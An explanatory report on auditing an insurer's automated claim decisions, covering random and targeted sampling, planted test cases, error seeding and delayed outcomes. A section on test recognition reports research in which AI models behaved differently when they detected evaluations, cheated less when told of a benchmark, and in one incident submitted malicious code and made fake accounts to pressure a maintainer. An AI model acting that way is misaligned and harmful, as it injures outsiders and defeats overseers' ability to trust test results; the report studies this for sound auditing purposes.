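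The insurer should also sample from separate lists, as these auditors do. Suppose it refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 weekly claims and 3% of those refusals are wrong. A random sample of 100 claims would contain only about ten refusals, and there is a 74% chance that none of them would be wrongful. Checking 100 refusals instead reduces that chance to 5%.

Separate checks on refusals matter most when someone profits from refusing. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes a trial that began that year in which companies use AI and data analytics to review requests for selected services before Medicare pays. Medicare will reward the companies for reducing unnecessary spending, which gives them a financial reason to wrongly refuse requests.

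### Why targeted audits can't measure the error rate

Medicare measures improper payments separately from recovering them. MedPAC explains that recovery audit contractors carry out targeted audits and other contractors investigate suspicious claims, while CERT measures the improper payment rate. Targeted audits recover more money per case because auditors choose the cases where they expect to find the most, so the results are a poor guide to the other cases.

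The amount recovered can also move in the opposite direction from the error rate. If the insurer improves its targeting, it will recover more money even if the system makes no more mistakes than before. If it halves its audit staff, it will probably recover less, however many mistakes the system makes.

A worse problem arises when the insurer trains its risk model only on the results of targeted audits. Suppose past audits mostly covered large repair invoices, so the model gives these invoices high scores. Auditors check 100 of them a week and find eight wrong, and the insurer retrains the model on the results. Then the system starts getting 3% of small water-damage claims wrong. Auditors check none of these claims, so the new training data include no examples of the error and the model keeps giving the claims low scores. The targeting still seems to work well because auditors keep finding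 eight errors a week among the repair invoices.

To guard against this, the IRS trains its main risk-scoring formula on random audits and not on targeted ones, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Henderson and colleagues found that including non-random data helped their own models, so excluding the targeted results is probably unnecessary. It is important, though, that some of the training labels come from cases the model didn't choose.

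### Combining both aims

Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure average underreported tax. They used the National Research Program's audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small stand-in for the taxpayer population, because they already knew the audit result for every return.

In each simulated year, a selection method chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000, with 500 pieces of information available about each. Audit results arrived late, so the choices for 2008 could use only the results from 2006, and the selections for the first two years were random. Henderson and colleagues repeated the simulation 20 times, each time with a different 80% of the data.

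Their new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method converts the predictions into scores, with a setting that controls how strongly it favors high predictions.
3. It groups returns with similar scores into bins.
4. For each audit, it picks a bin at random, favoring bins with high scores, and then picks a return at random within that bin.
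5. It weights the results by each return's chance of selection. An optional minimum chance for every bin works as a random floor.

The table compares two versions of this method with simpler ones. "Bias" is the average error in the estimate of mean underreporting, and "spread" is the estimate's standard deviation across the simulations. Both are percentages of the true mean.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
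|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some random; estimate from the model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits; estimate from the random ones only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 1 | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 2 | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

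Random selection is unbiased in theory, so its 1.5% is probably due to chance. The targeted methods all found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences among the targeted methods were within the margin of error.

Version 2 gave up little revenue and had almost no bias, but the spread of its estimates was 1.7 times that of random selection. By my calculation, its 600 audits measured average underreporting about as precisely as 216 random ones would have. The method suits an agency that also wants to collect revenue, but not an operator that only wants to measure the error rate.

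The biased estimates were often closer to the truth. The model-based estimate with some random audits was typically off by about 10%, counting both bias and spread, compared with 25% for version 2. Henderson and colleagues still consider an estimate unacceptable for many public purposes if it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. I think there is a good practical reason to agree. Random errors tend to average out over several years, but a bias may not, and an agency can't tell how large the bias is without random audits. Henderson and colleagues could measure it in their simulation only because every return already had a label.

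Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, so missing some kinds of error did not noticeably reduce revenue in this test. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the tax data were so noisy that the method audited many ordinary returns anyway. They warn that this accidental variety might not be enough with a larger population and budget. The two years of random audits at the start probably helped too. The study is therefore stronger evidence that targeted audits distort estimates than that they lose money by missing new kinds of error.

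The IRS now uses AI models to choose returns for its research audits, and it draws two samples. For tax year 2021, it drew 1,500 returns from the whole population, with every return having some chance of selection, and another 2,500 that the models predicted would yield large changes. It dropped the old method after tax year 2019, before evaluating the new one. GAO reported that the IRS wrote an evaluation plan in October 2024 but had not finished it. In May 2025, officials said that work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

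### When audits deter

Tax audits can also change behavior, because someone who might be audited has a reason to be honest even if no audit takes place. In the working paper *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) use random audits to study how auditing affects the general taxpayer population. They say the long decline in audit rates has harmed voluntary compliance as well as audit revenue.

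Suppose a repair shop can add $500 to an invoice. If the insurer audits the invoice, it discovers the fraud, takes back the $500, and the shop loses another $4,500 in fines and future business. The total penalty is $5,000. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of audit × total penalty > gain

Here the chance of an audit must be above 10%, or above 11.1% if auditors catch only 90% of inflated invoices. With a 1% audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000.

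Economists call this kind of situation an inspection game. The payoffs for one invoice are:

| | Shop bills honestly | Shop adds $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer doesn't audit | Insurer $0, shop $0 | Insurer −$500, shop +$500 |
| Insurer audits | Insurer −$40, shop $0 | Insurer −$40, shop −$4,500 |

If the insurer always audits, the shop is honest and the insurer wastes $40 an invoice. But if the insurer stops auditing, the shop starts cheating. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The insurer audits 10% of invoices, which leaves the shop indifferent between cheating and honesty. The shop inflates 8% of them, which leaves the insurer indifferent about auditing, since 8% of $500 is $40. Fraud and audits then cost the insurer an average of $40 per invoice.

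The insurer can do much better by publicly committing to audit 11% of invoices, whatever it finds. Honesty is then the shop's best choice, and the audits cost only $4.40 per invoice. The commitment is hard to keep because the audits will find almost nothing, so a manager may cut them. Higher penalties don't remove this problem. Doubling the total penalty to $10,000 halves the audit rate needed for deterrence, but without a commitment the shop still inflates 8% of its invoices.

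Audits also have to be unpredictable. If the insurer checks every invoice above $2,000 and none below it, a dishonest shop will bill $1,950. Deterrence depends on the chance of an audit for the particular claim someone might falsify, not on the average across all claims. Under the 40/60 split from the previous section, a claim the system is confident about has a 0.67% chance of being checked, so deterring a $500 fraud would take a penalty of $75,000. A sample designed for measurement can therefore be a weak deterrent, especially if people learn which claims look safe to the system.

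The same reasoning applies to claimants who exaggerate losses and to staff. A reviewer who approves files without reading them saves some time on each one but could lose their job. Even a small chance of being caught may deter the reviewer, if they know about the checks and believe the employer will act on the results.

The insurer can't use the deterrence formula to decide how often to check an automated system for mistakes. The system gains nothing from misreading an exclusion, so raising the audit rate from 1% to 10% won't by itself make it more accurate. The audits help only if someone uses the results to fix the system or correct its decisions.

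Audits can still deter people around the system, such as vendors and claimants. A vendor paid for each claim its software closes may gain from careless decisions, but a contract can penalize the errors that audits find. Claimants may also discover a mistake and exploit it, for example by submitting more of the invoices that the system wrongly approves. If developers train the system on audit results, its own behavior could change too, but it might improve mainly on the kinds of claims that auditors check.

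### Objections to random audits

The main complaint about random tax audits is that they burden honest people. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, about 319 of every 600 random audits (53.1%) found less than $200. Version 1 of Adaptive Bin Sampling reduced this to about 226 of every 600. Audits that find nothing can seem unfair, and Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting they can also harm later compliance. Better targeting reduces this burden while preserving the estimate, but it doesn't come close to eliminating it.

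The objection is much weaker when the insurer is checking its own system. A reviewer can usually decide a claim again from the file, without contacting the claimant. Asking the claimant for more documents brings the burden back, so the insurer should do so only when the reviewer can't decide from the file. It should also tell the claimant that it is checking its own decision and that they aren't under suspicion.

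Critics also point out that random audits bring in little money, and an agency under pressure to raise revenue will be tempted to move every examiner to more profitable cases. But those cases are profitable partly because the IRS uses random audits to learn where to look. A low yield may also mean that most people are honest or that the audits deter those who aren't.

A stronger version of this objection is that an agency may be doing more random audits than it needs. The IRS cut its sample from about 14,000 returns to 4,000 and can still produce a national estimate, though a less certain one. Whether the larger sample was worth its cost depends on what the IRS would have done with the extra detail. Similarly, a separate error rate for each product line is worth paying for only if it would change how the insurer handles at least one of them.

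## Planting cases with known answers

A planted case, such as a made-up claim that the new policy terms exclude, can reveal a predictable fault within hours, while the insurer's 100 random checks a week take nearly two weeks on average to find one.

The insurer can test its reviewers in a similar way by slipping planted errors into their queue, which are decisions it knows to be wrong.

### Building and inserting planted cases

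Old claims with settled outcomes make the best test cases. The insurer changes the names, dates and account numbers but keeps the claimant's wording, the crooked scans and the spelling mistakes. A new exclusion has no old claims, so the insurer takes a real claim and changes the one fact that decides it. It should also plant a near-identical claim that the policy does cover, because a system that refused everything would pass a test made up only of excluded claims. Claims the system got wrong in past spot checks are worth planting too, to see whether the fix still works. Someone other than the person who wrote the case should independently decide the correct answer, because a wrong answer key produces false alarms.

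As well as having realistic files, planted claims should arrive through the normal channels at ordinary times, from policies with a plausible history. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, studied how evidence reaches each of its sections before planting cases. The laboratory's quality division creates the samples and submits them.

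To keep planted claims from having real effects, the insurer needs a register of them that the deciding system can't read. The payment software checks each approved claim against the register and stops the planted ones. The programs that send letters, set financial reserves, report suspected fraud and collect training data need the same check. Each planted policy should also name a bank account that the insurer controls, so that the insurer gets back any payment the check misses.

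Agents are harder to contain because they can cause harm before they reach a final decision. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that went wrong at the government institute in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted. An insurer whose agent can email repair shops should give it a simulated mailbox whenever it handles a planted claim.

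The insurer should retire a planted case when the rules change its answer, when someone recognizes it, or when it may have entered the system's training data. It should also limit how often it reuses each case. A case the system has always passed can still be useful after an update.

### What planted cases can measure

When the system gets a planted case wrong, the insurer learns that the system can mishandle that kind of claim. The fault probably began between the last such case the system got right and the first it got wrong.

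The insurer chooses what to plant, so the failure rate on planted cases doesn't estimate the natural error rate, and planted cases have to stay out of the random sample. If 50 planted errors were mixed into 1,000 sampled claims with five natural errors, the apparent error rate would rise from 0.5% to 5.2%. Planted cases also don't replace the random floor, since the floor can catch faults nobody imagined.

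If a fault affects every claim of a certain kind, one planted case reveals it. Many faults affect only some of them, for example when the system misses an exclusion only if the cause of damage appears on the second page. The formula for clean random checks gives the number of planted cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure:

| Share of such claims the fault affects | Planted cases needed |
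|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |

The insurer needs this many planted cases for each kind of failure, and the cases have to differ from one another, because it learns little more from submitting the same claim 14 times than from submitting it once.

How quickly the insurer finds the fault depends on how often it plants. If it plants one case of a given kind every T days, and the fault affects a share q of such claims, the average delay is:

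average delay = T × (1/q − 1/2)

If the insurer plants one case a week for each kind of failure, it finds a fault that affects every claim of the planted type after 3.5 days on average, and one that affects half of them after 10.5 days. At $125,000 a week in extra losses, those delays cost about $62,500 and $187,500. Planting one case a day shortens them to half a day and a day and a half. For 20 kinds of failure, that means 140 planted claims a week, which is a lot to write and keep realistic, so the insurer should probably save daily planting for new rules and recent updates.

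### Estimating how many errors reviewers missed

Planting errors, a method called error seeding, shows what share of wrong decisions reviewers catch. The insurer needs this share to correct its reported error rate, and can also use it to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed.

Say the insurer reviews 625 doubtful claims and slips in 50 planted errors. Reviewers find 40 of the planted errors and 20 natural ones, and a second reviewer confirms that the 20 are real. If both kinds are equally easy to find, reviewers have found 80% of each:

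natural errors = natural errors found / share of planted errors found = 20 / (40/50) = 25

About five natural errors therefore remain in the batch. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. The original total, including the errors already found, could plausibly be anywhere from 20, which would mean the reviewers missed none, to about 31.

Ecologists use the same arithmetic, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. The insurer can use this method without planting anything if two people review the same batch independently. Suppose the first reviewer finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 16 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all errors, the batch contains 30. Together they found 28, so two errors remain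 undetected.

Both estimates fail when some errors are easier to find than others. For example, a batch might have 20 obvious errors, which each of two reviewers catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer would find about 20 errors, and about 16 of these would be the same. The estimated total would then be about 24 errors instead of 40, so each reviewer would seem to have caught about 80% of the errors when they had caught only half.

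Error seeding has the same weakness if the planted errors are more obvious than the natural ones. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 82% of misspelled amounts but only 31% of misapplied rules, as the online workers did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The insurer plants misspelled amounts, but its natural errors are all misapplied rules. If reviewers find 20 natural errors, the formula gives a total of 24, so the insurer would think four remained. The true total is about 65, which leaves about 45 undetected.

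Planted errors probably tend to be too easy to catch, because whoever writes them needs an answer that nobody can dispute. The insurer can reduce this problem by doing the calculation separately for each type of error, and by planting copies of errors that reviewers missed and customers or later events exposed. Planting also raises the share of wrong decisions, in this batch from 4% to 11%. People miss fewer errors when errors are common, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

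### Airports, crime laboratories and online labeling

Airport screeners see planted cases during normal shifts. Threat image projection software adds prerecorded images of threats, such as bombs, to X-ray images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). The UK's aviation security programme regulates its use for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ has supported this for over 20 years, according to the company's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

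Scoring one person reliably takes many planted images. Among 728 screeners at a European airport, who were shown about 1.2 million planted images in total, roughly 100 images per screener gave a reasonably reliable score if the images weren't too easy. An insurer that plants two errors a week in each reviewer's queue would need about a year to reach 100. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling data and using a large library of images that represent the items screeners are meant to find.

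The airport also found that screeners' scores on the projected images predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that performance on planted cases can carry over to more realistic ones. Planted images can also reveal changes in performance over time. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then fell faster as the shift went on.

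Realism remains a problem at airports, where screeners who rated a sample of projected images saw visible flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%.

Crime laboratories usually tell analysts when they are taking a proficiency test. Houston's crime laboratory instead sends test materials through the normal workflow, and by late 2016 analysts in five sections did not know which cases were tests, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016). From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901. Analysts identified only 51 as tests, though some suspicions may have gone unrecorded.

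*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's programme will eventually provide error rates for each discipline. US courts consider such rates when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The argument is reasonable if the test cases resemble real casework in type and difficulty, but a laboratory that plants mostly easy cases will get an error rate that is too low.

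The error rate in Houston's blind firearms tests depends on whether inconclusive answers count as errors. From December 2015 to June 2021, examiners made 570 determinations in 51 blind cases, and none was unsatisfactory. But they called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive when the bullets or cartridge cases definitely did or did not come from the same gun. The effective sample was also smaller than 570, because determinations from the same case aren't independent. By the rule of three, 570 independent determinations without an error would rule out error rates above about 0.5%, but 51 independent cases would rule out only rates above about 6%.

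Companies that pay online workers to label data mix in gold questions, which have known answers, and drop workers who get too many wrong. Ten gold questions only roughly separate careful workers from guessers. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a worker who guesses on yes-or-no questions passes 5% of the time, while a worker who is right 90% of the time fails 7% of the time.

A worker's score also depends on the mix of answers. If one gold question in five shows a cancerous cell, a worker who always answers "healthy" will score 80%. Operators should therefore score missed targets and false alarms separately. They should also replace gold questions before workers learn them.

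### When AI models recognize a test

Language models can often recognize a test from its text. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

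Researchers often report this ability as an AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found values from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at recognizing tests.

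A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. An operator who searches that reasoning for the word "test" may underestimate how often the model detects tests.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded whether each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

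Mythos 5 raised the possibility during only 2% of runs that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its limits. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models showed much more test awareness on both measures, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%.

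Models can also mistake real cases for planted ones. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a planted persona. When researchers later asked about the maintainer, it often cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers keep such files. A claims system that expects tests could treat an odd but genuine claim as a planted one.

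A system that recognizes a planted case distorts the results only if it then behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single test environment.

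Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so recognizing a test doesn't always make a system look better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. The line added in peralice's experiment also hinted at the test's purpose, which may explain part of its effect. A planted claim should therefore have a few ordinary complications, so that the exclusion it tests isn't its only unusual feature.

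Spot checks of real decisions avoid the problem because the insurer picks the claims to check after the system has decided them. If the system does much better on planted claims than on spot-checked claims of the same kind, the insurer should trust the spot checks.

### Checking whether planted cases stand out

The insurer can test whether its planted claims pass for real ones by mixing 50 of them with 50 real claims and asking someone who didn't write the planted ones to sort the two. It should repeat the test with a language model, preferably the one that decides the claims, and with a simple statistical classifier that sees only details such as submission times and file sizes. Someone guessing would sort at least 59 of the 100 correctly only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests the planted claims stand out. A lower score doesn't prove that they blend in, because someone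 who can sort 60% correctly in the long run will still score below 59 about 38% of the time.

The sorting test needs real claims that are a fair comparison for the planted ones. Li and colleagues found that the AI model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. If a language model writes the insurer's planted claims and customers write the real ones, the test may pick up this difference in style. That is a flaw in the planted claims, and using customers' own wording fixes it. But if the real claims come from last year and the planted ones use this year's form, the test will exaggerate how easily the system could tell them apart in current work.

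The result can also change with the model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models were close to guessing when they sorted test runs from real use. Later models that UK AISI tested, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, could all reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked. The insurer should therefore repeat the sorting test whenever it changes the model behind its system.

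Replaying real cases seems to be the most reliable way to make planted ones blend in. Williams and colleagues had the model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. The model labeled 5.1% of the results as tests, about the same rate as for untouched conversations.

Agents' work is harder to replay because it depends on the state of other systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate an agent's tool responses, then showed pairs of real and simulated runs to a second model, the judge, and asked it to pick the real one. At first the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. They had tuned the simulator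 against that judge, so a stronger one might still tell the runs apart.

The insurer can also check whether planting changes the system's decisions. It takes recently audited claims, disguises them as it would any planted case, and resubmits them to the same version of the system. It should include claims the system got right as well as those it got wrong, because a system whose answers vary will correct some of its past errors by chance. If the system makes clearly fewer errors on the copies than on the originals, the insurer should still investigate every planted case the system gets wrong, but should treat the ones it gets right as only weak evidence that it handles real claims correctly.

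## Using outcomes that arrive late

In practice, the insurer's outcomes arrive at different times, rather than all together after 13 weeks as assumed so far. One claimant may appeal within days, while a disputed repair invoice may take three months to settle. The insurer can learn something from the early outcomes if it knows how many are still to come.

### Recording when each outcome became known

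For every claim, the insurer should store the decision date, the outcome, and the date it learned the outcome. If an outcome later changes, the insurer should add a new entry and keep the old one. A database that holds only the latest status can't show what the insurer knew four weeks after a decision.

If the software overwrites old entries, regular copies of the database can show when each outcome first appeared. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) used weekly copies of a database of armed conflict in Africa, collected over 11 months, to find the week in which each event first appeared.

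The insurer should also record whether it expects an outcome for each claim. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* treats this separately from how long the outcome takes to arrive. The outcome is blank both for a claim awaiting an invoice and for a refused claim that nobody will look at again, but waiting makes sense only for the first.

### Estimating the total from early outcomes

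A maturity curve shows what share of eventual outcomes is known at each point after a decision. Suppose the insurer counts reversals, which are decisions it changes after an appeal, an invoice or a new document shows they were wrong. For decisions from weeks old enough to have complete outcomes, it finds that 20% of reversals arrived within four weeks, 60% within eight and all within 13.

Other curves rise much faster at first. In the advertising data used in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), 58.7% of conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) came on the first day and the rest were spread over a month.

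Now take the 10,000 claims from a week that ended four weeks ago, with 12 reversals so far:

expected total = reversals so far / share that normally arrives by this age = 12 / 0.20 = 60

That is an error rate of 0.6%, but 12 is a small count. If reversals are independent, the 95% range for the expected four-week count is 6.2 to 21, so the expected total could be from 31 to 105. If 36 reversals have arrived after eight weeks, the estimate is still 60, but the range narrows to 42 to 83. Neither range includes error in the curve. If the four-week share has varied from 15% to 25% in the past, the first estimate could be as high as 80 or as low as 48 for that reason alone.

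Even a rough estimate would reveal the feared fault well before week 13. At a 3% error rate, a week's claims eventually produce 300 reversals, and 60 of those arrive within four weeks, where the usual number is 10. This assumes the new errors surface as quickly as the old ones did.

### Reporting triangles

Insurers have long used the same arithmetic to estimate what they owe on accidents that nobody has reported yet. They arrange past reports in a triangle, with a row for each period and a column for each age:

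| Claims decided | Reversals by 4 weeks | By 8 weeks | By 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks ago | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 8 weeks ago | 11 | 33 | ? |
| 4 weeks ago | 12 | ? | ? |

The chain ladder method fills the gaps using development factors, which measure the growth from one column to the next. Between four and eight weeks, reversals grew from 21 to 63 across the two rows that have both figures, a factor of 3. Between eight and 13 weeks, they grew from 30 to 50, a factor of 1.67. Multiplying the newest week's 12 reversals by both factors gives an estimated total of about 60 (12 × 3 × 1.67). *ibnr with chain ladder method using r* (2013) explains that insurers call the difference between the estimated total and the amount known so far IBNR, for "incurred but not reported". In this example, IBNR is about 48.

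The triangle uses the half-complete week as well as the complete one, so it reflects changes sooner than a curve drawn only from complete weeks. But with so few rows, one odd week can badly distort a factor.

Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate nowcasting, and they used it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. Newer methods, such as the one in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025), use information about each event to estimate both how often events occur and how late people report them. In the conflict data, delays depended on the severity and location of the local conflict, and these effects differed between countries. The insurer should at least draw separate curves for approvals and refusals, if each group has enough reversals.

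### When the delay itself changes

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, state the difficulty as a formula:

early rate = eventual rate × share that has arrived

The early rate alone doesn't show whether there are fewer outcomes or they are just arriving more slowly. If the insurer's appeals team clears its backlog, 40% of reversals may arrive within four weeks instead of 20%. An ordinary week with 60 eventual reversals then has 24 by week four, and the insurer, using the old curve, estimates a total of 120, which looks like a breach of the 1% limit. If the team falls behind and only 10% arrive in time, a week that will eventually have 120 reversals has only 12 by week four, and the insurer estimates the usual 60 and misses the problem.

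Changes in volume can also make the delay seem to change. Suppose the insurer draws its curve from all the reversals that arrive this week, and its weekly intake doubled four weeks ago. Recent claims are now overrepresented, so 33% of these reversals have delays under four weeks, although the true share is still 20%. Grouping reversals by the week of the decision avoids this error.

The insurer should therefore track the appeals backlog alongside the reversals. Spot checks of the same weeks also help, because their results don't depend on how quickly people appeal.

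### Delayed-feedback models in advertising

Advertisers need a prediction for every click, and many buyers take days or weeks to buy. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) addressed conversions that came up to a month after someone saw an advertisement. His model estimates the chance of a conversion and the delay together, and treats a recent click without a conversion as unresolved. If p is the chance that a click ever converts and F is the share of conversions that normally arrive by its current age, then:

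chance that a silent click will still convert = p × (1 − F) / (1 − p × F)

With p at 10% and F at 50%, the chance is 5.3%. Counting the click as a failure would set it to zero.

*Display advertising* (2017) lists the model's assumptions, including that the true chance of conversion doesn't change over time and that nobody undoes a conversion. The insurer can't rely on either, because a fault changes the chance of an error and a higher appeal body may overturn a reversal.

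In online shopping, a later refund can overturn a sale that has already been counted. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, using data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao. A model that predicted unrefunded sales directly overestimated them by about 24%. A model that predicted sales and refunds separately overestimated unrefunded sales by only 4%, although it ranked customers hardly any better.

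*TWICE* uses recent clicks to estimate how many people will convert, and newly arrived conversions from older clicks to update its estimate of the delay pattern. It also corrects for changes in volume. In a live test on the advertising system of the video app Kwai, it raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. These gains show that the predictions helped choose advertisements, which is only indirect evidence that the method would track an error rate well. The method assumes that the delay pattern within each group of similar clicks stays stable over the conversion window. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) note in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers and can change over time.

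Kwai's system serves billions of requests a day, but an insurer with about 50 reversals a week has too little data for a model like Kwai's and will probably do as well with a triangle.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only after certain decisions. For example, a lender can't see whether a refused borrower would have defaulted, and an insurer can't confirm fraud in a claim that nobody investigates. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. It occurs when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients and then judge a diagnosis using only those patients.

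Say 20 of the insurer's 50 weekly errors are wrongful payments and 30 are wrongful refusals. The insurer eventually discovers all the wrongful payments, but only three of the people wrongly refused appeal. However long it waits, the insurer will see only 23 errors, an error rate of 0.23%. A maturity curve can't correct this, since it counts only the outcomes that eventually arrive.

Lenders have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants give inaccurate estimates of a credit algorithm's accuracy for all applicants. Retraining on accepted cases can make the problem worse. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker sees only accepted cases that turned out well, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

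### Randomised approvals

A lender can approve a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, chosen at random, to see whether they repay. For example, it might approve 50 out of 1,000 such applicants. If ten default at a cost of $5,000 each and the other 40 loans earn $500 each, the experiment loses $30,000. The default rate among refused applicants could still be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Borrowers who default also suffer, and in bail or medicine the harm from a random decision may be unacceptable.

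Approving only applicants just below the cutoff would probably lose less money, but it would provide no information about those far below it. Smaller loans also limit the loss, although someone who repays $500 might not have repaid $10,000.

This remedy hardly works for the insurer, because paying a refused claim doesn't reveal whether the claim was valid. Someone has to investigate the claim to find out.

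### Random review of refusals

Reviewing 100 random refusals a week costs the insurer $4,000, and state unemployment agencies already audit refusals this way. This works for decisions a reviewer can settle from the file. A lender's reviewer can tell whether a refusal followed the lending policy, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

The results need weighting. Suppose a payment system flags and blocks 80 of 100 frauds. The operator investigates a random tenth of the flagged payments and learns about the 20 missed frauds from customers. It then has labels for only eight of the frauds that the system caught, so the system seems to catch 8 of 28, or 29%. Counting each investigated payment ten times gives the correct 80%.

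*A Temporal Algebraic Framework* tested this on 284,807 card transactions with simulated audits of 10% of flagged payments. Over 15 runs, the unweighted estimate of the catch rate was about 43 percentage points too low, while the weighted estimate was off by half a point on average. An alternative that filled in missing labels with the model's own adjusted probabilities was off by one point when labels arrived immediately and by 14 when they were delayed.

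The weights must match how the operator chose the cases. In another of the paper's simulations, auditors were six times as likely to check a flagged case if it was a true positive. Weights that ignored this preference made the estimated catch rate about 23 points too high. An investigator who picks the most suspicious files from a supposedly random list could cause the same error.

### Bounds on the missing outcomes

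An insurer that can't afford more reviews can still work out how bad the missing outcomes could be. Say 50 of the week's 1,000 refusals go to appeal and three prove wrong. Including the 20 wrongful payments, the week had 23 errors if the other 950 refusals were all right and 973 if they were all wrong. The error rate is therefore between 0.23% and 9.7%, a range too wide to be useful.

We can narrow this range by assuming that unappealed refusals are wrong no more often than appealed ones, which were wrong 6% of the time. The unappealed refusals would then include at most 57 errors, and the overall error rate would be at most 0.8%. This assumption is reasonable if people with good cases tend to appeal, but it fails if they give up because appealing is exhausting, as it was for the Michigan woman who spent months fighting a wrongful Medicaid denial.

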